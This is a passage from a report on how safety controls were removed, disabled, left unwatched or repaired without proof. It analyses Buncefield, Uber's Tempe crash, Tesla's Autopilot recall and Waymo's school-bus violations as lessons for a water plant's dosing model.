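A check for implausible readings might have caught the stuck gauge, because the level in a tank should rise as it fills. The official report says that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm in this situation. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the installed system already had a similar function, but staff had not set it up correctly for this tank. A dosing model needs the same kind of check, because a chlorine reading stuck at a normal value looks like good control and gives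 the model no basis for changing the dose.

The regulators blamed the overflow on the stuck gauge and the disabled switch, but traced both failures to management that put keeping fuel moving ahead of safety. Independent auditors had examined the site's management systems. Its safety report described the walls around the tanks as meeting industry codes, but the joints in several of them leaked during the fire. Courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. No AI was involved, but the case closely matches a water works, because contractors maintained the equipment and staff relied on one instrument for both routine control and alarms.

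### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, published its findings as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had weakened or neglected three controls:

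- The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it because it was incompatible with Uber's own software, as Streetsblog USA reports.
- Test cars used to carry two staff. Uber cut this to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019).
- Uber recorded its drivers and could check afterwards whether they had watched the road. The NTSB found that it rarely did.

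According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her and restarted its prediction of her path each time. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless braking. The driver had been watching a video on her phone and looked up too late to avoid the collision.

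The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber's risk assessment, supervision of drivers, and lack of measures against complacency, a weakness that experiments on automation bias also find in radiologists. Uber's test division had no formal safety plan and no separate safety team.

Uber had a practical reason for each decision. Two braking systems could give conflicting commands, and the second person's main job was to label events on a computer. But someone in the next seat would probably have noticed a driver watching a video, so Uber also lost an informal safeguard. By March 2018, the safety of pedestrians such as Herzberg depended on experimental software and one driver's attention.

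Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is a useful test, but engineers who know exactly how an accident happened can usually write software that avoids it, so the result is much weaker evidence of how the software would respond to a different unusual pedestrian.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

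Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. On 12 December 2023, after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records Tesla's conclusion that in some circumstances the system's controls might not be enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla did not accept the regulator's findings about poor driver monitoring, according to Electrek (2024), but agreed to add warnings through a software update.

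NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that by January 2026 Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%. This makes the recall a success by the usual measure, but it does not show that drivers paid more attention after the update.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the adequacy of the remedy in April 2024. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that updated cars had been in at least 20 crashes by then. This number alone doesn't show whether the remedy reduced crashes. That would require comparing the same cars' crash rates per mile driven with Autopilot before and after the update.

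NHTSA's own tests are better evidence because they directly compare the control before and after the repair. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers could not identify a difference between the old and new software in the timing of the first driver warnings. This result does not cover driving with a working camera. Auto Dealer Today adds that part of the remedy took effect only if the driver opted in and that the driver could reverse it, which makes that part a weak control against inattention.

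Tesla's overall figures are much more favourable. For the first quarter of 2024, the company reported one crash per 7.63 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 955,000 miles without it. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the eightfold difference overstates the benefit by an unknown amount. The figures also do not show whether the warning works, which is NHTSA's question, because Autopilot could be safer than manual driving on average even with an ineffective warning.

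Fatal crashes with Tesla's driver assistance engaged have continued to come to light. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes one in Missouri involving a 2024 Model Y. It isn't clear whether this car was part of the recall, so the crash is little evidence either way about the remedy. Opening an inquiry doesn't show that the remedy failed either.

For an operator, the equivalent of Tesla's update might be a new prompt for control-room staff to confirm they have checked a dose. The vendor can show that the prompt appears on every screen, but the operator needs to know whether it helps staff catch more bad doses. It can test this by inserting bad doses into supervised exercises before and after the change and comparing the share that staff catch.

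### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes a recall to the interaction of two software features. Its cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With both features running, the software sometimes classified a stationary car as blocking the bus, so the car drove off. Neither feature was broken, so this is a good example of the accidents that STPA is meant to identify. It also shows why a plant should retest the whole system after updating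 one part.

The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated its cars' software between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, when all of them already had the update. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted more violations than that. Its letter that November listed 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about its software updates. Those five are weak evidence that the finished repair failed, because some of the cars may not have had it yet. Later violations are harder to explain that way. Waymo received its 20th citation on 1 December (Community Impact, 2025), and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to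 Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026).

The rate may have fallen, but there were too few violations to tell. Austin recorded five in the roughly five school weeks between the letter and mid-January, compared with the seven or eight expected at the old rate. Even if the update had changed nothing, there would be about a one in four chance of recording five or fewer.

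One of the January violations had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released the report in March.

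Waymo's November update may therefore have fixed the fault it was written for but left other ways for its cars to pass a stopped bus. An operator should judge a repair by whether the hazard has become rarer, not only by whether one cause is gone. The assistant's mistake also shows that human oversight can remove protection. In a water treatment plant, a remote employee could be allowed to stop the pump at any time but need a second, independent reading to restart it. A false alarm would then keep the pump off for longer, so this arrangement suits a plant that has treated water in storage.

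While the repair was still unproven, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The NTSB's account makes this somewhat plausible, since five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January. But comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, and a single incident doesn't provide that information.

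Waymo reports 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, adds the claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. If those figures are right, replacing the taxis with human drivers would probably lead to more injuries overall. The taxis could still have a serious fault around school buses, because stopped buses make up a tiny part of all driving. Suspending service for a few hours a day would have reduced that risk and kept most of the general benefit.

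Waymo did restrict its service after other faults. According to NHTSA (2026), it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 to reduce the risk of its cars driving into floodwater while it worked on a permanent fix. It also restricted freeway driving after a similar recall over closed construction zones. The equivalent for a plant is to return to the fallback, at least in the conditions where the fault occurs, until tests show that the repair works.

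NHTSA opened an inquiry into the school-bus remedy on 6 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said the update was complete. The weekly rate could still have dropped sharply after the update, because that period lasted nearly a year, while the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months.

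Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citations since March (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). About 20 school weeks passed between then and the inquiry. If Austin's cameras and police kept working as before, even one violation a week would have produced about 20 citations in that city alone, so something has very probably improved. The cause may have been a later update or better training for remote assistants rather than the recall remedy. Waymo argues that recall rules do not suit software that improves continuously. Frequent updates get repairs into cars quickly, but they also make it harder to tell which repair worked, and a routine update introduced this fault.

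On 30 November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two more faults. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had issued a recall over closed freeway lanes earlier in the year. The hand-signal fault resembles the one with the buses, because in both cases the car stopped and then set off too soon. A search for every situation in which the cars must wait for permission to move might have revealed both faults together.

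### How the controls were lost

The four cases involve different technology, but the controls failed in ways that an operator can look for.

| How the control was lost | Examples | How an operator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Second person in Uber's test car | Before cutting a post, list what that person notices and prevents |
| Disabled | Volvo's braking, Buncefield's switch | Keep a register of disabled controls, and inspect each control after its test |
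| Unwatched | Buncefield's gauge, recordings of Uber's drivers | Name someone to review the records each week, with authority to act |
| Repaired without proof | Tesla's warnings, Waymo's response to school buses | Measure the hazard before and after the repair |

A register of disabled controls would have included only one of these two. Uber knew that it had switched off the Volvo's braking and could have recorded it. Nobody at Buncefield knew that the switch could not work, so it would have gone unlisted until someone inspected it.

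Records that nobody reviews can be worse than no records if managers count them as a control. Uber had recordings, and Buncefield's contractor had been called out repeatedly for the same gauge, but both accidents still happened. At the water works, a log of rejected doses protects customers only if someone reads it and can switch the model off.

Three of these cases involve road vehicles, and some of their lessons apply to a plant better than others. Removing a safeguard without reassessing the rest is as easy in a control room as in a test car. Proving that a repair works is harder for a plant, because Waymo has thousands of cars and cameras on school buses record their mistakes, whereas a single plant would have to rely mostly on seeded cases.

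### Hindsight and selection

Hindsight bias makes the signs that pointed to an accident seem obvious afterwards. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had been told how a historical event turned out judged that outcome more likely than people who had not. A reader who knows that Buncefield exploded will see 14 stuck readings as a clear warning, but a supervisor in November 2005 saw a nuisance that he had fixed many times before, among dozens of other problems.

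One way to guard against this bias is to look for what people said before the accident. A Buncefield supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable, and the operations manager had offered to resign over the pressure of work, so some people could see the danger at the time. There is less evidence that anyone saw the danger of the missing padlock, whose purpose nobody on the site understood.

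Selection bias is harder to correct. Investigators go where something has gone wrong, so they rarely visit depots where a switch was disabled but the gauge kept working. Suppose they found a disabled trip at all four plants that had a certain kind of accident. The share of all plants with a disabled trip could still be 5% or 50%, because the investigators never looked at the others. Medical device recalls have the same limit. Austin's violations are unusually well documented because its buses carry cameras, and a district without cameras might have had just as many violations.

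Individual cases are still strong evidence of how accidents can happen. One accident is enough to show that a test can leave a switch disabled, or that a remote assistant can send a correctly stopped car past a school bus. An operator doesn't need to know how often these things happen before taking ten minutes to check whether they could happen at its own site.

To find out how common disabled trips are, engineers have to inspect plants that have not had an accident. If they examined the trips at 60 randomly chosen water works and found none disabled, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all water works had a disabled trip. They would have to arrive unannounced, because staff with a week's notice could repair the faults first.
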